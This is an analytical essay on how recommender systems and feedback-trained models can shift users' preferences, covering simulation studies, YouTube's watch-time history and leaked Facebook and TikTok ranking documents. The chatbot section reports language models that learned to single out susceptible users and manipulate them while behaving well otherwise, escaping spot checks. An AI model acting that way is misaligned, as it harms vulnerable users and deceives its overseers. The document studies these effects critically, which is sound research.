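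The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action in each situation. With left-wing users, the trained policy used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify their preferences. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. For the remaining half it showed them mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation made centrists immune to the effect, and the policy mostly showed them what they already preferred. The same pattern appeared with users whose starting tastes were absent from the recommender's training.

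Showing right-wing posts to the strong left user can increase his total clicks because 30 posts leave time to make up for the clicks lost. At his starting probabilities, replacing seven left-wing posts with right-wing ones loses about 2 clicks. If those seven posts raised his click probability to 0.75, the last 15 posts would bring about 5 more clicks than they would have at his starting probabilities. He clicks right-wing posts so rarely when they are shown that immediate clicks cannot explain why the policy shows them. This makes the simulation a much clearer case of tampering than a real feed that shows people extreme posts from their own side.

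A crude alternative, however, earned similar total reward. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then kept to whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training kept arriving at the polarising policy even though a gentler one did about as well. The result also suggests that a designer could have avoided the tampering without losing many clicks. The comparison is slightly flawed, since about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side and polarise the user a little by accident.

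The definition also covers behaviour that most people wouldn't call manipulation. A music service that varies its recommendations so that listeners don't tire of a band would meet the definition, because it would choose differently if repetition never bored anyone.

### When the ranker is myopic

Most platforms describe rankers that predict only the user's next response, and such rankers would choose the mild video. If every deployed system worked only this way, Russell's mechanism would not operate, however easily posts changed people.

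Some platforms do train for longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend of using reinforcement learning to optimise long-term engagement, and cite work at YouTube and Meta that improved results in production. Kasirzadeh and Evans also note that Facebook has adopted such methods. This research shows that the systems exist, but not how much of any feed they control.

A myopic learner, which counts only immediate reward, can still come to favour later reward, depending on how engineers select among learners. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with deliberately simple tests. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data, as when a recommender alters its users' tastes or drives some users away. The incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the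 learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. A myopic learner would normally behave that way, because its training does not count benefits that arrive later.

One test works like the two videos. At each step the learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point at the next step. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ set to zero, training should still favour defecting, because the extra point comes one step too late. Ordinary training did produce learners that defected.

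Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because their earlier cooperation earned them points, so the procedure copied them. Many populations ended up cooperating even though every learner still trained with γ at zero. This was more common with large populations and frequent selection.

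Learners came to cooperate even when selection took place after every step and used only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner cooperating now had probably cooperated a step earlier, so its current reward still carried information about its past behaviour. The same correlation can mislead a learner even without outer selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning with the discount factor γ set to zero kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A one-step horizon therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

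The same paper also describes a toy news recommender, scored on how accurately it predicted which article each user would click, so it scored better when users were easier to predict. In the simulation, showing a topic always increases a user's interest in it, and how often users return depends on how much they like the top article. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. A recommender can therefore make its audience easier to predict without changing anyone's interests, if the users it predicts badly leave. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

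A/B testing also selects among learners, though much more slowly. In a fourteen-day test, a version that showed the provocative video would beat one that showed the mild video by 121 minutes to 84, so the company would probably ship the provocative version. A company that judges versions by retention would also count effects that appear even later, as well as the loss of users who leave, which the toy news recommender does not count.

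The comparison has limits. For an A/B test, someone must first build a version that happens to show the provocative video, perhaps by changing a weight for another reason. A two-week test also usually compares a few versions once, whereas population-based training in the news simulation selected among 20 recommenders every ten steps. In the simple tests, more frequent selection among more learners produced more failures, so A/B testing may exert only weak pressure toward them. Krueger and colleagues offer no data from a real platform to show how weak.

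Context swapping, a remedy tested in the same work, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that invests in changing one set of users has moved on before the benefit arrives. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where cooperation still reached 20%. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

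Unlike context swapping, an A/B test normally keeps each person with one version throughout, so if a version changes its users, any resulting gains count towards its own results. Reassigning people every day would credit many of those gains to other versions, but the company could then no longer learn which version people were still using happily after a month.

### Change without any incentive

Even a thoroughly myopic system can change its users. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse this mathematically. They represent a user's tastes and each item as directions in space. The user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for complete dislike. After each recommendation the tastes move according to

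new tastes ∝ old tastes + η × affinity × item

where η sets how impressionable the user is. The sign ∝ means that the result is rescaled to length 1. Tastes move towards items the user likes and away from items she dislikes.

Suppose η is 0.1 and an item lies 60 degrees from a user's tastes, which gives an affinity of 0.5. If the system shows her the item repeatedly, her affinity rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty, even though the recommender has learned nothing more about her. Repeatedly showing her almost any item she mildly liked at the start would have had the same effect.

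Maximising affinity is therefore nearly trivial in this model. The system only has to find an item for which the user already has some affinity and keep showing it to her. The total shortfall in affinity, compared with a feed of perfect matches, never exceeds a fixed amount, however long she stays. A platform could mistake her rising ratings for evidence of better recommendations, when her tastes had adapted to what it showed her.

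If the system gives each user the nearest available item, everyone who started near a given item ends up with the same tastes, though the population as a whole may still have many different ones. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse, and distinguish it from polarisation.

These results depend on a feedback loop that only strengthens liking. Real users also get bored, as Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge, and someone who hears the same song twenty times may well like it less. The model shows that preferences can shift even when the recommender is myopic, but it does not establish that repetition usually causes such shifts.

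### Penalising a shift before it happens

If both long-horizon and myopic systems can change people, a designer might want to estimate the change before launching a system. Carroll and colleagues propose doing this with ordinary logs of what users saw and chose. They train a neural network to predict a user's next choice by inferring her tastes from her history. A designer can then simulate a new policy by letting it recommend an item, drawing a choice from the network's prediction, adding that choice to the history and repeating.

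Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues name some "safe shifts", changes that a designer is prepared to trust, rather than trying to list the bad ones. These safe shifts define a trust region within which a policy's influence counts as acceptable. One candidate is no change from the user's initial tastes. Another is "natural preference shifts", the changes that would occur if the system recommended items at random.

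The distance from a safe shift is the value of the items the user chose under the policy, judged by her actual tastes, minus their value judged by the safe ones. If she now enjoys hours of videos that her earlier self would have found worthless, the distance is large. Carroll and colleagues then train a policy to maximise the sum of three equally weighted scores: engagement under her actual tastes, and the value of the same items under each of the two kinds of safe tastes.

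They tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes are known. These users gradually adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to serve. The table gives total scores over a user's interactions for policies trained directly on the simulated users.

| Policy | Engagement | Same items, judged by initial tastes | Same items, judged by tastes under random recommendations |
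|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement learning policy got the most engagement and moved users' tastes into one small region. What users ended up choosing had no value to them when judged by their initial tastes. The myopic policy moved their tastes in the same direction, but less far. Under random recommendations, their tastes drifted the opposite way.

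The penalty largely stopped the long-horizon policy from doing this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but by their own figures it is 30%, which a company would notice. The penalised policy also gets less engagement than the plain myopic one. Its high scores in the last two columns are partly to be expected, since training maximised those scores directly.

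On a real platform, the designer would have to rely on the learned model of users, which made important errors. When policies were scored against users' tastes under random recommendations, the model estimated 2.05 for the unpenalised reinforcement learner, whose true score was −1.09. The model therefore overestimated the score most for the policy it was supposed to flag. It still ranked the penalised policy well above the unpenalised one, and a penalised policy trained entirely in the learned model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users.

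The choice of baseline is also disputable. A penalty for moving away from initial tastes counts against a feed that introduces someone to jazz. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same problem about rewarding a system according to a model of what the user originally wanted, because someone who develops an interest in politics on her own would keep getting a feed based on her old interests. A baseline of random recommendations avoids holding people to their initial tastes, but it still reflects what is in the platform's pool. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless policies.

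Dean and Morgenstern reach a similar goal by choosing items whose influences cancel out. If no item matches a user's tastes exactly, repeatedly showing her the nearest one will pull her tastes towards it. Choosing at random between an item 30 degrees to one side of her tastes and another 30 degrees to the other side keeps them roughly where they were. In this two-item case, the method fails if the items are more than 45 degrees away on each side, because small chance movements then grow. The guarantee also requires users to become less impressionable over time.

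### Letting users switch

Competition might limit the harm without anyone defining a safe shift. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, explored this in a simulated network where each person is a cooperator or a defector and plays a prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour. People tend to copy neighbours who do better, and someone linked to a defector may ask the recommender for a new contact. Carvalho measures engagement by these changes of contact, and the benefit to society by the final share of cooperators.

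Maximising changes of contact conflicts with maximising cooperation because people with cooperative neighbours have no reason to ask for new ones. Recommenders trained to maximise changes generally left few cooperators, while those trained to maximise cooperation left more. The exception was a network of 30 people, where the best recommender trained to maximise changes left about half of them cooperating.

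In a larger network of 1,000 people, users could also copy their neighbours' choice of recommender. A system meant to promote cooperation started with 10% of users and ended with more than half, whether its rival was an engagement maximiser or a simple rule that suggests neighbours of neighbours. When the engagement maximiser competed with the simple rule, it also started with 10% of users but fell to 7.5%.

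Carvalho concludes that competition generally helps, but the experiment gives this weak support. Training recommenders on such a large network took too much computation, so he used hand-written substitutes. The "engagement maximiser" in these contests suggests people at random. It did not maximise engagement, since users changed contacts far more when it competed with the cooperative system than when it was the only recommender. The simulated users also copy whoever does better in the game, so a harmful recommender tends to lose followers, whereas people on a real platform may be unable to tell that a different feed would have served them better.

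### What simulated users can establish

In all these studies, the researchers chose the rules for how users respond to what they are shown, and they chose different rules. Suppose a recommender shows a right-wing article to a left-wing reader. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, her interest in right-wing articles rises, because showing any topic increases interest in it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, she becomes keener on left-wing articles. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the effect depends on whether she liked the article. The same recommendation policy could therefore polarise readers under one set of rules and moderate them under another.

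The studies show whether a particular training method will exploit the way users respond, if they respond as the model assumes. This helps researchers compare methods, because they can keep the users the same and change only the horizon or the selection procedure. The results can also expose weak remedies. When context swapping performs poorly in a small simulation built by its own inventors, engineers have good reason not to rely on it in a real feed.

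The authors mostly acknowledge this. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built their news simulation so that its users change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose conditions under which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), rewards simulated recommenders for deliberately moving political beliefs. Sparr states that the thesis does not aim to prove that such tampering is happening or is even possible with current methods.

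Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* suggests studying the links between what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. A platform's logs record what users engage with and what they are shown, but the simulations rely on assumptions about what users think. Measuring users' views would require surveying them repeatedly, preferably after randomly assigning them to different feeds, because views also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

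### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Researchers have extended the same concern to chatbots, which can compose a reply for each user instead of choosing from existing posts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to act in roles such as therapist and booking assistant, using feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful or manipulative replies. The models learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and manipulate them, while mostly behaving well with everyone else, even when susceptible users were a small minority. Random checks of conversations could easily miss this. Using another language model to filter the training data helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Because these users were also simulated, the experiment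 shows what training on such feedback can produce, but not how often real users give it.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that chatbot training relies too heavily on immediate satisfaction, such as ratings of a single reply, and so misses harms that build up slowly, including lost skills and emotional dependence. They want training to take account of users' long-term well-being. This is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Although they favour a longer horizon, their proposal is compatible with Russell's warning, because his concerns a system that accumulates clicks. If the provocative video leaves the viewer worse off, a three-day horizon does harm when the sum counts her minutes. With a sum that counted her well-being instead, the system could learn over the same three days to avoid a video that was pleasant today and harmful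 tomorrow.

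## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time and satisfaction

YouTube has changed the proxy that its recommender optimises more than once since 2011. Its managers and engineers have explained many of the changes publicly, but without giving the ranking weights or most of the test results.

Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering who spent over a decade building the system, gives the company's version of the history in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and shared links. The personalised system that followed took a click as a sign of what someone wanted. Goodrow says YouTube learned in 2011 that clicks could be misleading. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos and find that each showed somebody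 in a bedroom talking about the match, but the system would still count each click in the video's favour.

### From clicks to minutes

YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and its search ranking in October. Between the two changes, Eric Meyerson, who ran communications with video creators, explained the reasons in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. He wrote that YouTube had built its suggestions and search to drive views, which rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. YouTube would now favour videos that increased the time people spent watching, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Whatever YouTube's individual models predicted, its stated goal already extended beyond the next click, so a short video could earn credit for starting a long session.

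Meyerson argued that people who watch more are happier with what they find, and that longer viewing gives creators more engaged audiences and more chances to earn money. He also noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube plenty of room to grow. Longer viewing can create those chances to earn money even if viewers are no happier. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people also watch for longer when content becomes harder to stop watching, and they may gain nothing from doing so.

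According to Goodrow, views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube added watch time to its recommendations. A company that launched only changes that raised views would have cancelled this one. The effect on total viewing time is less clear. Meyerson reported that it rose immediately across the site. The technology news site Softpedia, in *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, reported that total time and views had both fallen since January, while the average view had lengthened from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. Combined with Goodrow's 20%, those averages would mean that total time fell by about 7%, but the figures may cover different months. In its announcement about search, YouTube summarised its experimental results as "less clicking, more watching" but gave no numbers.

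### A billion hours a day

YouTube's managers then set a watch-time goal of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, according to an account by Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, then the chief executive, in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018). Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports the company's claim that, after the switch, watch time grew by 50% a year. It gives daily viewing as more than 300 million hours, or over 500 million according to an unnamed source. At 50% a year, 300 million hours becomes a billion in three years. When Goodrow later appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the host gave the daily figure as over a billion.

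Under a company-wide watch-time target, an hour of linear algebra videos counts the same as an hour of videos that the viewer regrets watching instead of sleeping.

The growth is weak evidence that watch time was a better proxy than clicks. More people got smartphones and faster connections in those years, and creators uploaded far more video. YouTube might have grown at least as quickly with the old ranking. It would have needed to keep a holdout group on the click-based system for years to find out. The 20% fall in views is easier to attribute to the change, because it was large and immediate.

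### Expected watch time per impression

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes how YouTube's ranking model learned from watch time. The model was meant to predict how many minutes of viewing would follow from an impression, which is one display of a video to one user. Most impressions lead to no viewing because the user doesn't click.

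They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Trained on clicks in the ordinary way, it learns the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. The engineers instead gave each clicked impression a weight equal to the time watched, and each unclicked impression a weight of 1. A four-minute view then counts like four clicks, and the model learns these odds:

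odds = total minutes watched ÷ number of unclicked impressions

In an invented example, YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times.

| | Clicks | Average minutes per click | Total minutes | Learned odds | Minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 50 | 4 | 200 | 200/950 = 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Video B | 150 | 0.5 | 75 | 75/850 = 0.09 | 0.075 |

Ranking by clicks puts B first by three to one. Ranking by the learned odds puts A first by more than two to one.

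The odds are slightly higher than the true minutes per impression because the divisor leaves out impressions that got a click. Covington and colleagues accept this because clicks are rare on YouTube. But the error grows with the click rate, from 5% for A to 18% for B, so it favours videos that attract clicks. A third video with 150 clicks averaging 1.25 minutes would get 0.19 minutes of watch time per impression, a little less than A, but it would rank above A because its odds would be 0.22.

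The engineers tested the weights on pairs of impressions from the same page, one clicked and one not. If the model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the time watched on the clicked one as an error. Giving every impression equal weight raised this error by 4.1%. The test shows that the weights make the model better at predicting watch time, but it could not measure whether people valued the time they spent watching. Covington and colleagues acknowledge that they rarely observe whether a user was satisfied. YouTube already had likes and surveys, but too few to cover rarely watched videos, so the engineers trained the model that picks candidate videos on completed views instead.

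With that model, the engineers also found that a more accurate prediction can make a worse feed. They trained it to predict the next video a person would watch. Somebody who has just searched for Taylor Swift will probably watch one of the search results, so a model given that search can predict well by listing the same results again. Those results performed very poorly as homepage recommendations. The engineers solved the problem by withholding the order of past searches from the model.

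### Longer videos and racier thumbnails

Creators began adapting to the new measure at once. In his 2012 post, Meyerson mentioned that some had shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more watch time. He advised against both, since padding a video makes it harder to hold an audience.

Edwin Chen, a former YouTube employee who has also worked at Facebook and Twitter, gives a different account in *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* He recalls that optimising for watch time led to "longer videos for the sake of longer videos", and to clicks on videos with racy thumbnails. He gives no data, and the post promotes his data-labelling company.

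YouTube may be right to blame racy thumbnails on optimising for clicks, and Chen may also be right to blame them on optimising for watch time. Watch time per impression is the click rate multiplied by the minutes watched per click, so a thumbnail that attracts more clicks increases watch time unless viewers leave much sooner. If a racier thumbnail doubled video A's clicks to 100 and cut the average view from four minutes to 2.5, its total would rise from 200 minutes to 250. Optimising for watch time can also favour longer videos. Watching three minutes of a ten-minute video adds more watch time than watching half of a five-minute one, even if the viewer of the longer video gave up in disappointment.

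The arithmetic makes Chen's account plausible, but it can't establish that ranking by watch time made YouTube videos longer. That would require knowing how long videos would have become under the old ranking. Keeping a group of viewers on the old ranking wouldn't show this, because they would still be choosing from videos made for the new one. A better test would introduce the change in different countries at different times and compare the length of videos by creators whose audiences are mostly local.

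### A recommender with a horizon of hours

Covington and colleagues' model predicts the viewing that follows from a single impression. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes part of YouTube's recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to count later viewing as well. After the system recommends a video, training raises the probability of recommending it again in similar circumstances, in proportion to the total reward over the next 4 to 10 hours. A video the user doesn't click earns no immediate reward. Other responses earn amounts that reflect "different user activities", but the paper doesn't give the formula.

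This horizon is long enough to reward a video that keeps someone watching until two in the morning, but too short to credit a video for changing the viewer's taste in a way that increases viewing the next day, as the provocative video in the earlier example did. The system is also only one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranks its candidates, so the learned policy doesn't control the final feed.

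Much of the work concerned the feedback loop in the training data. The policy learns from the logs of older systems, which showed some videos far more than others. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system mostly showed the worst ones. Without a correction, the new policy chooses items in proportion to their value multiplied by how often the old system showed them. By that formula, it picks the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst. The correction divides the weight of each logged example by the estimated probability that the older systems would have shown it, so rarely shown items count for more. With this correction, the policy learns to pick the best item.

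On YouTube, this correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos. Watch time did not change significantly, but the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". A second correction, which accounts for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. They counted this as an improvement too. Meyerson had explained in 2012 why YouTube no longer trusted the number of views. Accepting a rise in either measure as evidence of enjoyment also makes a team more likely to find such evidence.

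The percentages can't be added together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. They also don't show that a longer horizon helps. Both versions in every test used the same reward, so the gains came from pursuing that reward more effectively. The paper reporting the tests refers to improving users' long-term satisfaction, but the tests ran for days and mainly measured viewing time.

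### Adding ratings to clicks

By 2019 YouTube's engineers were also training a ranker on signs of satisfaction. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019) describes the system that chose what to suggest beside the current video. The model predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and whether the user dismisses a suggestion. The system combines these predictions into one score by weighted multiplication, so a very low prediction for one behaviour can pull the whole score down. Engineers set the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction.

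A network that predicts several behaviours can become worse at predicting each one. Zhao and colleagues divided part of the network into "experts" and used training to set how much each prediction drew on each expert. Compared with a smaller conventional network, a version with eight experts increased the time people spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and improved a satisfaction measure based on survey ratings by 3.07%. A conventional network of the same larger size improved these measures by 0.1% and 1.89%, so more than half of the improvement in satisfaction may have come from size alone. The conventional networks also predicted several behaviours, so the experiment did not measure what YouTube gained by adding satisfaction.

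YouTube also tried to correct for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top. Without a correction, a video that the old ranker placed first would collect extra clicks, and the next ranker would be trained on those clicks as evidence of the video's appeal. A small side network learned how much of the response to a video was due to its position, and YouTube ignored that part when ranking. Time spent on recommended videos rose by 0.24%.

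Goodrow describes a further proxy, "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. To explain why this was needed, he says he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking.

Ranking by valued watch time can reverse the order again. Suppose viewers give four or five stars for 30% of video A's 200 minutes of watch time and 90% of video B's 75. A then has 60 valued minutes and B has 67.5, so B ranks first again, as it did by clicks.

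YouTube trains a model to predict the survey answers it doesn't get, and tests it on real answers held back from training. Goodrow doesn't report how accurate the predictions are, and Cunningham and colleagues found that such predictions can be weak.

In 2021 a creator asked whether YouTube would prefer viewers to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. Goodrow replied that it depended on which they would find more satisfying, and that satisfaction mattered most "after responsibility" (Tubefilter, 2021). But YouTube still told users, on a page that was online in January 2022, that longer watch time suggests they found a video more valuable. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet policy, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, and cites a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues at Google. That paper lists both engagement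 and satisfaction objectives but omits their weights, so it doesn't show which YouTube prioritises.

### Demoting borderline videos

A viewer may be satisfied by a video that YouTube would rather not spread. Goodrow gives the example of someone who highly rates a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Better surveys would not solve this problem, because YouTube now has a goal for society that can conflict with the viewer's own goals.

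In 2011 YouTube stopped recommending videos that its software classified as racy or violent, and in 2015 it began demoting sensational tabloid material. In 2019 it extended these limits to "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as a claim that orange juice can cure cancer. Human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, with help from doctors on medical subjects. A model trained on their judgements assesses every video on the site. YouTube demotes whatever the model classifies as borderline, even if its other predictions are favourable.

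The company reports that this led to a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. By March 2021 it had extended the changes beyond the United States. Goodrow says recommended borderline content makes up well below 1% of consumption, and gives a goal of less than 0.5% of views. At a billion hours of viewing a day, 1% would be 10 million hours.

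These figures don't cover borderline videos that people reach through searches, subscriptions or links. They also rely on YouTube's own classifier, so the measure is itself a proxy. If the classifier misses a misleading video, YouTube doesn't demote it and presumably doesn't count it. If creators learned to avoid the classifier, the reported figure would improve while their videos misled as many people as before.

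Goodrow denies that the policy reduces viewing time on YouTube. He says that when the company demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that figure comes from a controlled comparison, it is good evidence that such videos reduced long-run engagement, but medical misinformation may affect viewers differently from gossip. He also says that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. This is weaker evidence, because a video that YouTube rarely recommends will get few views however engaging it is. Finally, he cites research finding that YouTube does not steer people towards extreme videos, which is a question for the independent audits.

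Between July 2020 and May 2021, after the policy began, volunteers flagged 3,362 videos for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, most often for reasons such as misinformation, violence, hate speech and spam. YouTube had recommended the videos in 71% of the reports, close to the share of all YouTube views that come from recommendations, which Brookings puts at around 70%. Mozilla concluded from its figure that the algorithm was to blame, but if the volunteers watched in the usual way, the figure would be about the same even if recommended videos were no more regrettable than others. The reports do show that viewers still came across such videos through recommendations, though people who volunteer to report regrets may not be typical.

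### Language models and watch histories

YouTube's engineers have since published more about how their models learn than about what they optimise. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) still describes a YouTube ranker that predicts several behaviours at once, and focuses on how to stop its training from breaking down as the model grows.

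In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from YouTube explained how the company adapts Gemini, Google's large language model, to recommend videos. Each video gets a code that the model can read like a word. Engineers first teach the model to connect the codes with text, such as the title of a tennis highlights video. They then train it on the sequences of videos that people have watched. This teaches the model what viewers tend to watch next, including videos they later regret watching. To distinguish those videos from the ones people valued, YouTube would still need survey answers or other evidence besides viewing history.

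## Leaked documents and source code from Facebook, TikTok and X

YouTube's managers and engineers chose what to publish about their ranking and left out the weights. For Facebook and TikTok, outsiders rely mostly on internal documents that employees leaked to journalists or lawyers obtained for lawsuits. X has published parts of its code. These sources include some numbers of the kind YouTube left out, and the internal documents also record staff arguments about what the ranking was doing.

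### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, but thought the time they did spend would be more valuable.

Facebook also made the change because its users had become less active. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021) reported this in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, using files that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. The company hoped that encouraging interaction would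 stop the decline and also be good for users.

Facebook measured meaningful social interactions, or MSI, by giving points to each kind of interaction. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or a message earned 30. The total also depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Ignoring those adjustments, two neighbours who insulted each other in 15 significant comments could earn a post as many points as 450 likes.

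Facebook's own data scientists wrote that its approach to ranking had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news", and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its ranking rewarded his company's most divisive work. In 2019 Facebook researchers collected complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and blamed the new ranking.

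The Polish estimate fits Immorlica and colleagues' model, in which creators change what they make to suit the ranking. But the party was estimating its own behaviour, and a party that has become nastier has a reason to blame Facebook. The data scientists had better evidence about which posts spread, but measuring how much the 2018 change contributed would require a comparison with users who kept the old ranking.

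Staff proposed removing a boost that the ranking gave to posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. This was likely to reduce the spread of false posts about politics and health. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the work, told colleagues that Zuckerberg was unwilling to apply the change broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. Facebook had introduced MSI as a stand-in for a healthier site, but by then proposed changes had to protect MSI itself.

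Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering at Facebook, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook has an integrity team to find and reduce the damage. Dani Lever, a spokesperson, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the data scientists' narrower claim that the weights were helping bad posts to spread.

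### The angry reaction

The weight given to emoji reactions has the best-documented history of any in Facebook's ranking. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus (2021) reconstructed it from Haugen's files in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. From 2017 the ranking counted each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook had found that posts with many reactions tended to keep people engaged. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

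In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes. The next year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff then proposed counting some reactions as one like or as nothing. Managers declined the proposal, which would have required them to accept that different emotions could have different values. In 2020, after further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook lowered every reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

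According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Lever confirmed in 2021 that the weight was still zero and said Facebook also reduces the distribution of posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions.

People rarely used the angry face, which makes the lack of any effect on activity less surprising. In 2020 they clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied about 2% of the points from those three buttons. But angry reactions cluster on particular posts. On a post with 100 likes and 100 angry faces, the angry faces would supply 500 of the 600 points. Removing the weight could therefore push the worst posts down the feed without changing most of it.

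This is stronger evidence than the Polish party's complaint, because Facebook changed the weights and measured what followed. But the rise in "love" and "sad" happened at the same time, and the Post doesn't report effect sizes or how long the test lasted. The length could matter, because in the Facebook experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the effect on activity reversed between one month and two years.

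### TikTok's equation

In 2021 someone with access to TikTok's internal papers gave the New York Times a document called "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing had written. Ben Smith (2021) published its simplified scoring formula in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is the predicted probability of an action, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value that TikTok assigns to that outcome. The formula is the usual weighted sum. Smith did not report the values, which matter a great deal because viewing time, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. If a second of viewing and a like had the same value, an expected 20 seconds of viewing would add 20 points to a video's score, while a like that was certain to happen would add only one.

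The engineers wrote that TikTok's ultimate goal was to add daily active users. To do this, the company optimised for retention (whether people come back) and time spent. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it can meet these goals without making viewers any better off.

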